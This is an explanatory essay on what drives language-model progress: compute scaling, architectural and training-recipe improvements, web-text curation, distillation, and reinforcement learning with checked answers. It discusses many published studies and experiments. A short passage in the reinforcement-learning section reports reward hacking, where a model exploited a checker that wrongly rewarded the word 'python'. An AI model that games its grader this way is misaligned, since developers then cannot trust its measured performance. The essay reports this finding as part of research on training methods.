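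At the frontier, these differences matter less than scale. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, training compute rose about 5,000-fold and the log-odds rose by 2.5. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than expected from its compute and developer. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure used for it is an outside estimate, but compute remained the largest factor when they excluded every model whose estimate came from the same source.

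Efficiency was more important for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own advantages contributed about equally. Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets and the use of larger models as teachers among those advantages, so not all of them are algorithmic.

Such differences are also a problem for Ho and colleagues' formula, which treats two models of the same date and size as equally efficient regardless of who made them. Whitfill objected that this can bias the estimated rate of progress if a laboratory's efficiency is related to the compute it uses. If the laboratories with the best methods also buy the most compute, the formula overestimates the value of compute, because it omits their better methods, and underestimates yearly progress. If those laboratories instead use their methods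 to get by with less compute, the errors are reversed. Gundlach and colleagues report Whitfill's finding that correcting for the bias could reduce the estimate of algorithmic progress by an order of magnitude. The developer terms in Mertens and colleagues' equation remove part of the bias, but not the part caused by differences among one company's own models.

### Retraining old and new designs

Experiments avoid this bias because the experimenter decides how much compute each method receives. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments in November 2025 with small models trained on C4, a standard collection of web text. They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They used 20 tokens per parameter and tried several learning rates for each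 variant.

| Older method | Newer method | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU, a formula for a unit's response to its input | SwiGLU, a later formula | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | Rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Rescaling signals after each block of calculations | Rescaling them before each block | 1.87 |
| Layer normalisation, the usual way of rescaling | RMSNorm, a simpler way | 1.09 |
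| Earlier learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | less than 1.05 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW, a variant of Adam | 1.87 |

Most of these gains are small, and together they amount to less than the individual results suggest. When the team reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one, not the 3.43 times those results implied. The team also noticed that papers introducing a method usually reported a larger benefit than later comparisons did.

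The team relied on published results for two innovations that are hard to test in small models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, seem to save at most half of the compute. Poor tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can increase training compute by 68%, but the team left this out of their totals because the evidence was too uncertain. They estimated that the innovations they had tested and others in the literature together accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

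The team then trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the gains from most innovations did not change with scale. The modern transformer's loss above its floor fell as compute to the power −0.093, compared with −0.089 for the 2017-style transformer, so the two curves are almost parallel. Replacing the optimiser also made little difference to the slope.

The LSTM's curve was clearly flatter, with an exponent of −0.067. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16. A later revision of the paper gives 7.9 and 29, the figures used earlier. With these slopes, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

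Ho and colleagues had also estimated that the transformer contributed a 7.2-fold efficiency gain (interval 3.3 to 46), roughly a fifth of all algorithmic gains. Their formula gave transformers and older designs the same exponents, which made the estimated advantage almost constant, so they could not have detected one that keeps growing.

### Chinchilla rebalancing

The other gain that depended strongly on scale came from dividing compute better between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute (C) on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both in equal proportion. Other researchers traced the error in the earlier rule to its reliance on small models, its omission of some parameters from the count, and one detail of the learning-rate schedule.

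The compute wasted by that error can be calculated without training any models. For 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the older rule prescribes about 370 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law prescribes about 20 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues put the older rule's model and dataset sizes into the Chinchilla law and calculated how much less compute would have given the same loss. By their formula, the saving is almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10^22 and 9.4-fold at 2 × 10^23. The older rule was nearly right for models of the size on which Kaplan and colleagues had based it, but it wasted more compute as developers trained larger models.

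This calculation assumes that developers would have kept following the older rule exactly, but in practice they used more data per parameter than it prescribed. GPT-3 used about 1.7 tokens per parameter, whereas the rule would have given it about a quarter of a token or less. In a similar comparison, Ho and colleagues estimated the saving at 1.75-fold for models like GPT-2 and fourfold for PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022. Tenfold is therefore probably too high an estimate of the improvement over actual practice.

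Gundlach and colleagues combined all these results for the compute frontier of 2025, which they put at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The total gain over an LSTM was 21,400-fold. Switching from the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer sized by Kaplan's rule contributed a factor of 846, and rebalancing contributed a factor of nearly 10. These two changes account for 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. All the other innovations contributed a combined factor of about 2.5.

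### Extrapolating from small models

The largest experiments used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2025 figure requires extrapolating the fitted curves by six orders of magnitude, and the 2023 figure by about five. Nobody has checked the result directly, and doing so would be extremely expensive. On these curves, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10^27 FLOP to match a modern transformer trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

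A small error in the slopes greatly changes the estimate over such a distance. The revised paper estimates a 3,360-fold gain up to 2023, about half the original version's 6,930-fold. When the team made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The curves fit the measurements closely, so random error is less of a concern than the possibility that the LSTM was poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little published work on how to scale one. As a precedent, they cite stochastic gradient descent, which researchers long considered far worse than Adam for transformers until someone found settings that closed most of the gap.

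Other evidence on the slopes is mixed. A study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, but studies of other text models found little difference between architectures. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers are thought to benefit more than LSTMs from long passages, so these tests may have understated the advantage of transformers.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The transformer's advantage grew within the range the team measured, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every variation they tried. A figure such as 6,930 is one point in a range that spans at least two orders of magnitude.

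This uncertainty also prevents anyone from finding the contribution of data by subtraction. Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text the same, so better data could in principle explain the difference between their total and Ho and colleagues' 22,000. That difference is 3.2-fold with the original estimate and 6.5-fold with the revised one. At the bottom of the range it is 45-fold, and at the top there is nothing left to explain. The two totals also start in different years, Ho and colleagues' in 2014 and Gundlach and colleagues' in 2012.

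### What a yearly rate means

Forecasts often use a single annual rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model of this kind to study whether AI systems could speed up their own development. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly growth of A. Capability depends on effective compute, A × T, where T is the training compute used.

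The model works only if an improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. If the benefit of a method increases with compute, A depends on T, and its growth has two sources:

growth of A = growth from new methods + s × growth of T

Here the growth rates are logarithmic, and s is the percentage by which efficiency rises when compute rises by 1%. For the series of ever larger transformers described earlier, new methods contribute nothing, and growth in compute produces the entire efficiency gain of 63% a year relative to an LSTM. A rate of algorithmic progress is therefore clear only for a given reference method and level of compute. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' results as efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

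The distinction matters most if compute stops growing. Better algorithms could continue to raise capability at the same rate under the simple model, but under the scale-dependent one, part of the measured progress would stop too, because it came from larger training runs. A laboratory with little compute would also gain less from published methods than the yearly figure suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues recognise this problem, but use threefold a year in their main calculation. At that rate, AI progress would accelerate without growth in human labour or compute if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the required effect would be about 42%. The conclusion that AI research is not yet accelerating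 by itself would still hold, by a much larger margin.

### Evidence from speed records

A public competition offers cleaner evidence about algorithms, though only for small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contributors try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28, about the level of the smallest GPT-2, as quickly as possible on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia processor. Entries in the main contest may use no more than about 124 million parameters for each token. Everyone trains on the same text, so any improvement must come from algorithms or from better use of the hardware. Each record comes with a log of what its author changed.

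Architectural changes account for the largest share of the gains in the main contest. Most are adjustments to the transformer, such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, rather than new designs on the scale of the transformer itself. The classification is approximate because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assigned each record to a single category, and many records combined several changes. Nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer calculations. Faster calculation contributed a factor of only about 1.1, although the starting code was already highly optimised.

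Efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year, measured from GPT-2's release in 2019 with the text and model size fixed. This is close to Gundlach and colleagues' rate for small models, and it counts against the strongest form of Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, because algorithms in the strict sense have continued to improve substantially. But many entries may be of little use elsewhere. Contributors tune their methods for one model size and one target, and Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some innovations are unlikely to work in larger models.

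The rules also exclude better text, so the competition cannot show whether algorithms or data contributed more. Attempts to reproduce GPT-2 with newer text give a rough idea of how much better text helps. The original models probably processed about 100 billion tokens, including many repetitions. A recent copy of the smallest model needed fewer than 10 billion to match its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. That is about a tenfold reduction, but the newer text was also less repetitive and may have resembled the test more closely. Text quality alone perhaps accounts for a two- to fourfold gain over the whole period, though this estimate rests on guesses about how OpenAI trained the original models.

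## An experiment that crossed seven model designs with seven datasets

In August 2025 Beren Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new text to separate the contributions of design and data. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published such an experiment on 8 September 2026. In their small models, text from 2025 gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency over text from 2019, while newer model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. But the two gains overlap, and most of the gain from data probably comes from better methods of selecting web pages, which could also count as algorithms.

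### Millidge's argument

Millidge thinks that between 2022 and 2024 developers mostly enlarged their models and improved their datasets, while the core architectures and training methods stayed largely the same. He compares Qwen3 with Llama 2 to show the effect of better data. Llama 2 learned mainly from ordinary web pages, which contain some mathematics and code by chance. Qwen3's developers added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. He likens the improvement to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. He also expects that a model of GPT-4's size would do much worse on every benchmark if trained on text like GPT-3's. Nobody has released such a model, so it is easy to mistake gains from data for gains from scale.

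The comparison is weakened because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, so some of the difference comes from additional training compute.

Millidge's other evidence is spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he could tell most of it came from large AI developers. He thought it plausible that this spending was growing three- to fourfold a year, as fast as spending on compute, but said he lacked the evidence to claim so. The spending shows that developers value the data, but not how much the data improves their models. Much of the data consists of expert answers and practice tasks for the later stages of training, which Patel and Han did not study.

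He had doubts about the thesis too. He wrote that he might be missing crucial considerations, and he saw signs that algorithms were starting to matter more, including new architectures from DeepSeek and Google and an optimiser called Muon. To test the thesis, he suggested training models with the same compute, using an architecture and training recipe from either 2022 or 2025 and data from either the Pile, an older public text collection, or Qwen3's training set. He expected the datasets to account for most of the difference between the models.

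In an online discussion of the essay, some readers looked for an answer in the totals that Gundlach and colleagues had published, which leave only about a factor of three unexplained. One of Gundlach's coauthors replied that the team did not claim that data filled the gap. Their method measures loss, and how loss relates to performance on practical tests is not well understood.

### How the experiment worked

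Patel and Han chose one published model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, beginning with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A recipe specifies the architecture, the optimiser, the initial parameter values and the learning-rate schedule. They also chose seven public text collections, or corpora. The oldest, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. The newest is Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive.

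Every model used the same tokenizer and read passages of 2,048 tokens, so the experiment leaves out any gains from better tokenizers or from handling longer passages. Patel and Han trained each combination of model design and dataset at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they tried several ways of dividing compute between model size and data, and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus.

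The researchers compared the combinations by OLMES, a score based on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They didn't use loss because it would have favoured models trained on text similar to the test text.

Patel and Han calculated compute efficiency gains by plotting score against compute and finding the least compute a newer combination needed to match the reference. At the largest budget, the gain was 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model recipes. They describe the data gain as 3.24 times as large, which is the ratio of the two factors. If the gains were independent, data would account for about 66% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

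### Why the gains do not multiply

If the two gains were independent, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to a joint gain of about 44-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Independence would imply 1.87-fold a year, which is about 2.4 standard deviations from the measured rate if the published error bars are one standard deviation and the errors are unrelated. The two gains therefore probably overlap.

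If both separate gains started from the combination of 2019, the credit again depends on the order of the changes:

| Order of changes | Gain from the model recipe | Gain from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe first, then text | 3.7-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Text first, then recipe | 1.25-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Average on a logarithmic scale | 2.1-fold | 7.0-fold |

This average, again the Shapley value, assigns about 72% of the credit to text and 28% to recipes. A developer who already had the 2025 text would have saved only a fifth of the compute by also adopting the 2025 recipe.

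Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted the formula

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

which explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% is a mixture of noise and interaction between recipes and corpora.

A hypothetical grid shows how this can be compatible with a joint gain of only 15-fold. Suppose the seven corpora add from 0 to 6 points in equal steps and the seven recipes add from 0 to 3. If these effects explain 88% of the variance, a typical combination departs from the formula by about 0.8 points. The formula puts the newest combination 9 points above the oldest. A 15-fold gain is 29% short of a 44-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to 2.6 points if the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The comparison uses only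 four combinations (old with old, new with new, and the two mixed pairs), so departures of 0.65 points in each would be enough to produce the shortfall. The formula can therefore fit the grid well on average and still greatly overstate the joint gain.

Adding gains in points is equivalent to multiplying gains in compute only if a tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points for every combination of model design and dataset. If the newest combination gains more, its lead in points corresponds to a smaller compute saving. The measured joint gain of 15-fold is therefore a better guide than the product of the separate gains.

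### What the experiment leaves out

The largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, is enough to train a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used almost 60,000 times as much compute. Improvements that help more at larger scales would therefore look small in this experiment, which is one reason the joint rate is only about half of Ho and colleagues' figure of threefold a year.

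The design also excludes the two scale-dependent changes that made up most of Gundlach and colleagues' total. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison doesn't include the switch from LSTMs. Patel and Han also found the best division of compute for every recipe, so even the 2019 recipe benefited from Chinchilla rebalancing. The factor of 3.7 therefore covers only later refinements to a transformer that was already the right size for its compute budget.

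Patel and Han think that compute savings are the wrong measure of much model research. Larger training runs fail in ways that small ones do not: gradients grow out of control, memory runs out, or training becomes too slow to be practical. Researchers have developed new ways of normalising signals to keep training stable. They have also developed FlashAttention, which makes better use of a GPU to run the transformer's central calculation faster. If an old design cannot complete a large run at all, no amount of extra compute would bring it level with a newer design that can, and an experiment with small models does not measure that advantage. Even at small scale, Patel and Han's version of GPT-3 became unstable on the Pile.

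The results depend just as much on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile contains 22 kinds of text, including medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and parliamentary debates, while OLMES questions are mostly about ordinary English prose. A programming test might well have reversed the order. Similarly, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on held-out web text. The 12-fold gain therefore applies to tests like OLMES, as Millidge would expect, since he defines better data as data that match the skills people measure.

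OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends instead measuring how well a model predicts one held-back dataset. OpenAI tracks its pretraining progress this way, and reports a log-perplexity (average loss per token) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. The measure suits a developer tracking overall progress better than it suits a crossed experiment, although averaging over several very different test collections would help.

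Noise and tuning add further uncertainty. Patel and Han trained each combination in the grid only once, but used at least three runs, with different random starting values, for the curves behind the main results. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small training runs predict the best corpus for a larger model, averages OLMES scores over three runs for each corpus at one billion parameters. Patel and Han also tuned mainly the learning rate. They had the developers' recommendations for small versions of OLMo-2 but fitted a formula for the other recipes, so some of OLMo-2's advantage may come from better settings. They expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to exceed their error bars.

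### How developers select web text

Data curation means turning raw pages into a training set. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a contest that reverses ImageNet's format. Entrants use a fixed training recipe and compete to build the best dataset, starting from 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl.

The team built its own dataset in four steps. A program first extracted the readable text from each page's code. Simple rules then discarded pages that were too short, repetitive or not in English, leaving 19.9% of the documents. Removing duplicates reduced this to 13.7%. Finally, a classifier scored each remaining document, and the team kept the top tenth, or 1.4% of the original collection.

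The classifier, fastText, is a small program that classifies a document by its words and short word sequences. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, made up of answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language. The other half was ordinary web text that had passed the rules. The classifier has no explicit definition of quality and selects pages that resemble the good examples.

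Li and colleagues measured several choices separately. Their score covers 22 tasks and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

| Choice | Parameters in the test model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better text extraction instead of Common Crawl's own | 1.4 billion | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Rules plus the classifier instead of rules alone | 1.4 billion | 27.5 | 30.2 |
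| Instructions and explanations as examples of good text instead of Wikipedia | 6.9 billion | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| Keeping the top 10% of documents instead of the top 20% | 6.9 billion | 38.7 | 41.0 |

It was hard to predict by intuition what would work. Ranking pages by how likely other pages were to link to them gave worse results than the rules alone. Adding Wikipedia, books and other respected sources improved weaker datasets but lowered the score of the team's own dataset from 31.1 to 29.5. Human judgments of quality were also of limited use in finding good training text.

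A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 280 billion tokens of the finished dataset, scored 5 percentage points higher than Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, while using one seventh of the compute. Llama 2's developers used a different training recipe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Removing text that overlapped with MMLU's questions did not lower the score, which suggests that the model's result did not come from having seen the answers.

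Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, processed 96 snapshots of Common Crawl in a similar way. Basic filtering left about 36 trillion tokens, removing duplicates within each snapshot reduced them to 20 trillion, and further rules produced the final 15 trillion. The team compared versions of the data by training two small models on each. These tests showed that it was a mistake to remove duplicates across all snapshots together, starting with the newest, which left as little as a tenth of the oldest ones. In a snapshot from 2013, the remaining text contained more advertising and lists of keywords than the discarded text, and a model trained on it did worse.

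For their second dataset, FineWeb-Edu, the team used Llama 3 70B to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a program that needs much less compute to imitate the ratings, and applied it to all of FineWeb. Keeping pages with a score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. The model reached about 33.6% on MMLU with 38 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion from the next best public corpus. The threshold balanced performance on these knowledge tests against performance on others such as HellaSwag. Models trained on the broader FineWeb were better at predicting general web pages and online forums.

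Li and colleagues used the same recipe to train on their own dataset and on FineWeb-Edu. Training on 140 billion tokens of their dataset gave higher scores, on both their main measure and MMLU, than training on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The two curation methods, published in the same month, therefore differed in efficiency by at least a factor of two on these tests.

Ultra-FineWeb, the 2025 corpus in Patel and Han's experiment, relies even more on training results. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested possible examples of good text before training a classifier on them. They trained a nearly finished one-billion-parameter model on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the candidate text, and measured the improvement. Each test took about 110 GPU hours instead of the 1,200 needed to train a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then used the successful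 examples to train a fastText classifier to select which pages to keep from FineWeb.

### Whether filtering still helps large models

Patel and Han suspect that better data would matter less in larger models. A small model has little capacity and learns more if it is trained only on useful text, while a large one may be unharmed by poor text and benefit from the additional facts in it.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the effect in an experiment with 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text. They trained models of different sizes on the raw text and on five filtered versions of it, for between one pass and many. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough compute it overtook all five filtered versions in models with at least 330 million parameters. Large models even benefited from additional documents whose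 words were in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

The result depends on how much compute is available relative to the amount of text. A developer with enough compute to exhaust the good pages in the small pool could gain from training on the rest. For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text would overtake text filtered by rules at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. This figure is very uncertain because they extrapolated from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. They also measured loss, and filtering may help more on tests of knowledge.

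Other results show that the benefits of filtering persist at larger scale. Li and colleagues trained models on ten datasets and found that scores at 1.4 billion parameters correlated strongly with scores at 6.9 billion (r = 0.919). In experiments with German text, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that a model repeating a strictly filtered collection kept a significant lead over one still reading new, randomly chosen pages. Doubling training on the filtered text to 200 billion tokens raised the score of a model with a billion parameters by 2.08 points, more than twice the improvement of a model with 350 million. Two models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) likewise began training with four passes through 570 billion tokens of filtered text, because their developers had earlier found that repeating good text could work better than one pass through a larger, poorer collection.

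Yet Wang and colleagues point out that FineWeb-Edu did better than FineWeb on HellaSwag with 8 billion training tokens, but that FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag and several other tests with 380 billion. The best filter for Patel and Han's models, which were trained on only a few billion tokens, may therefore be too strict for a longer run. The 12-fold gain would be the wrong figure for a current commercial model, but existing experiments do not show whether the right one is nearer to 2 or to 10.

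### Is a filter data or an algorithm?

At 10^19 FLOP, the models needed about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText already had 9 billion. The newer corpora's larger size could hardly have helped, so almost all of the 12-fold gain must come from which text the models were trained on. Most of the corpora are drawn from the same archive, Common Crawl, and the progress is largely in how the text is selected.

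Calling this progress in data makes practical sense because filtering produces a set of files that anyone can use with any model recipe. Patel and Han could swap one corpus for another without changing the training program. Curation also falls outside algorithmic progress in the strict sense.

But a filter is also a computer program, and researchers improve it by experiment, just as they improve an optimiser. The same program can process next year's web pages. If the archive is the data, a better filter is a better method of using them, and Ho and colleagues' original term, algorithmic progress, would fit after all. The classification greatly changes the result. Starting from the Shapley shares of 72% for text and 28% for recipes, the possibilities are:

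| Part of the text's contribution credited to curation methods | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 28% |
| Half | 36% | 64% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

Algorithms contribute more than data if more than about 30% of the text's contribution is credited to curation methods. Some of the credit could also go to compute. FineWeb-Edu's filter imitates ratings from Llama 3 70B, which is far larger than the models trained on the filtered text, so the gain depends partly on the compute Meta used for the larger model, as with distillation.

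For forecasting, it is more useful to distinguish finding new text from making better use of existing text. Patel and Han note that curation draws on a finite stock, so once a filter has found the best pages in an archive, further filtering can add little. They did not test whether synthetic text can extend the supply. They also credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that automated researchers could discover many of the kinds of improvements made to past corpora by trying different datasets and testing the resulting models. A forecaster who classes curation as data and assumes that only human effort or new web pages can improve it would miss this possibility. One reader in the discussion of Millidge's essay accepted that most algorithmic progress is data progress but replied that it still counts.

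## Expert data and reinforcement learning in recent models

Patel and Han's experiment covers pretraining, but much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from a later stage. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. No public study has measured how much of the resulting gains came from data and how much from algorithms. Separate experiments show that both can matter a great deal. They also show that the same training can double one model's score and barely change another's, because the effect depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

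### One problem, step by step

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model on the following problem. The pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. What wind speed gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet? With P = kAV³, the first case gives k = 1/256 and the second gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.7. The answer key gives 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

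Training starts with sampling, in which the program gives the model the same problem eight times. The answers differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. Before training, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 and 6.3% were 12.8. It usually got every step right up to the cube root.

A checker then extracts each final answer and compares it with the key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The usual training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each reward with those of the other answers in the group:

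advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight answers match the key, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the matching answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. When 6.3% of answers match, about 59% of groups contain no match.

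The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in matching answers more likely and those in the others less likely, and samples again from the changed model. Nobody grades the individual steps, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it was sound or faulty.

Data and algorithms both contribute at every step:

| Step | Data | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Problems and answer keys | Rules for dropping problems that are too easy or too hard |
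| Sampling | Expert examples from earlier training, which make some correct attempts likely | Number and length of attempts |
| Checking | Keys, software tests and experts' marking guides | The program that compares answers |
| Reinforcing | The model's own successful attempts | Formulas for the advantage and the loss, and the optimiser |

The model's own attempts are hard to classify as either data or algorithms. They are new training text, but producing them takes a model, a checker and a lot of compute. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which developers use compute to find good answers and then train the model to predict them. One could equally call reinforcement learning an algorithm for making data, just as one could call a web filter an algorithm.

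The checker that grades a model's answers during training can matter as much as the data or the algorithm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checking errors. In one audit, four versions of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Software tests tend to make the opposite error and pass faulty programs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent one. In a controlled experiment, a model reached 85.6% accuracy when trained with a sound checker, but only 0.6% with one that wrongly rewarded the word "python". A more efficient training algorithm would presumably have produced the same failure sooner.

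### The case for data

In his 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI*, Jack Morris argues for the importance of data by matching four breakthroughs with sources of data that developers had not used at scale before. Deep networks used ImageNet, transformers used the web, training on human ratings used people's judgments of good text, and reasoning models use verifiers such as calculators and compilers. The underlying methods were much older. For example, policy-gradient methods, the basis of reinforcement learning for language models, date from 1992.

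Morris suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer, LSTMs or some other design might have learned from the web instead. His main evidence is a team that spent about a year modifying a different architecture until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He infers that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it. But one case of two well-tuned designs performing about equally is weak evidence for such a limit, and Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs fell further behind transformers as compute grew. Verifiers also fit his argument poorly, because programmers had compilers for decades before reasoning models appeared, and a compiler yields useful training data only when a model can already write programs that sometimes work.

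Patel starts from how quickly weaker developers catch up. Epoch AI had reported that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but cannot copy its training settings or small architectural improvements that way. Patel reasons that if those hidden techniques drove most progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

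The inference has two weaknesses. A leading model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its training algorithms, so a competitor who copies the answers benefits from those algorithms without knowing what they are. Competitors can also learn methods from publications. DeepSeek published its combination of GRPO and checked answers, and most open reasoning models now use it, according to Gupta and Joshi. Rapid catching up therefore shows that the gains are easy to copy, but it is poor evidence about what produced them.

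Patel's account of the demand for expert data is better supported. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the task, so developers first buy examples from people who can do it. Surge AI and Mercor, a similar company, advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic merger reviews. Patel estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and marking guides and explain their reasoning.

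Millidge puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects it to reach tens of billions soon. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data. The spending includes practice environments, where a model does a task, such as repairing a program, and software checks the result. Neither the revenue nor the spending measures how much the data improve the models.

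Patel also doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. The comparison shows how far models are from human efficiency, but not how much algorithms have improved since 2019, because a large improvement could still leave a gap of this size.

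### How distillation distorts efficiency figures

The copying that Patel describes is a form of distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns to reproduce the worked solutions of a stronger one (the teacher). In reinforcement learning, a model may need hundreds of attempts to find a few good solutions. The student avoids most of this search because the teacher supplies good solutions from the start.

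Suppose that training the teacher takes 100 units of compute and training the student takes 3, roughly the proportions of BERT and DistilBERT. If the two perform about equally well and a researcher counts only the student's compute, efficiency appears to have risen 33-fold. Counting both gives 103 units, and the gain disappears. If ten students share one teacher, each accounts for 13 units and the gain is 7.7-fold. (These figures ignore the compute the teacher uses to write its solutions.)

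A developer with access to the teacher's answers needs only 3 units, so the 33-fold figure is useful for predicting how soon others can match an existing model. But it is misleading as a forecast for the leading developers, who have no better model to copy. As Epoch AI notes, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, but does not raise the capabilities a developer can reach with the largest amount of compute already in use.

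### The case for algorithms

The most extensive evidence for algorithms comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on a fixed collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and varied the training method. For each method they fitted the curve

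R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of correct answers after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B measures how steeply the curve rises.

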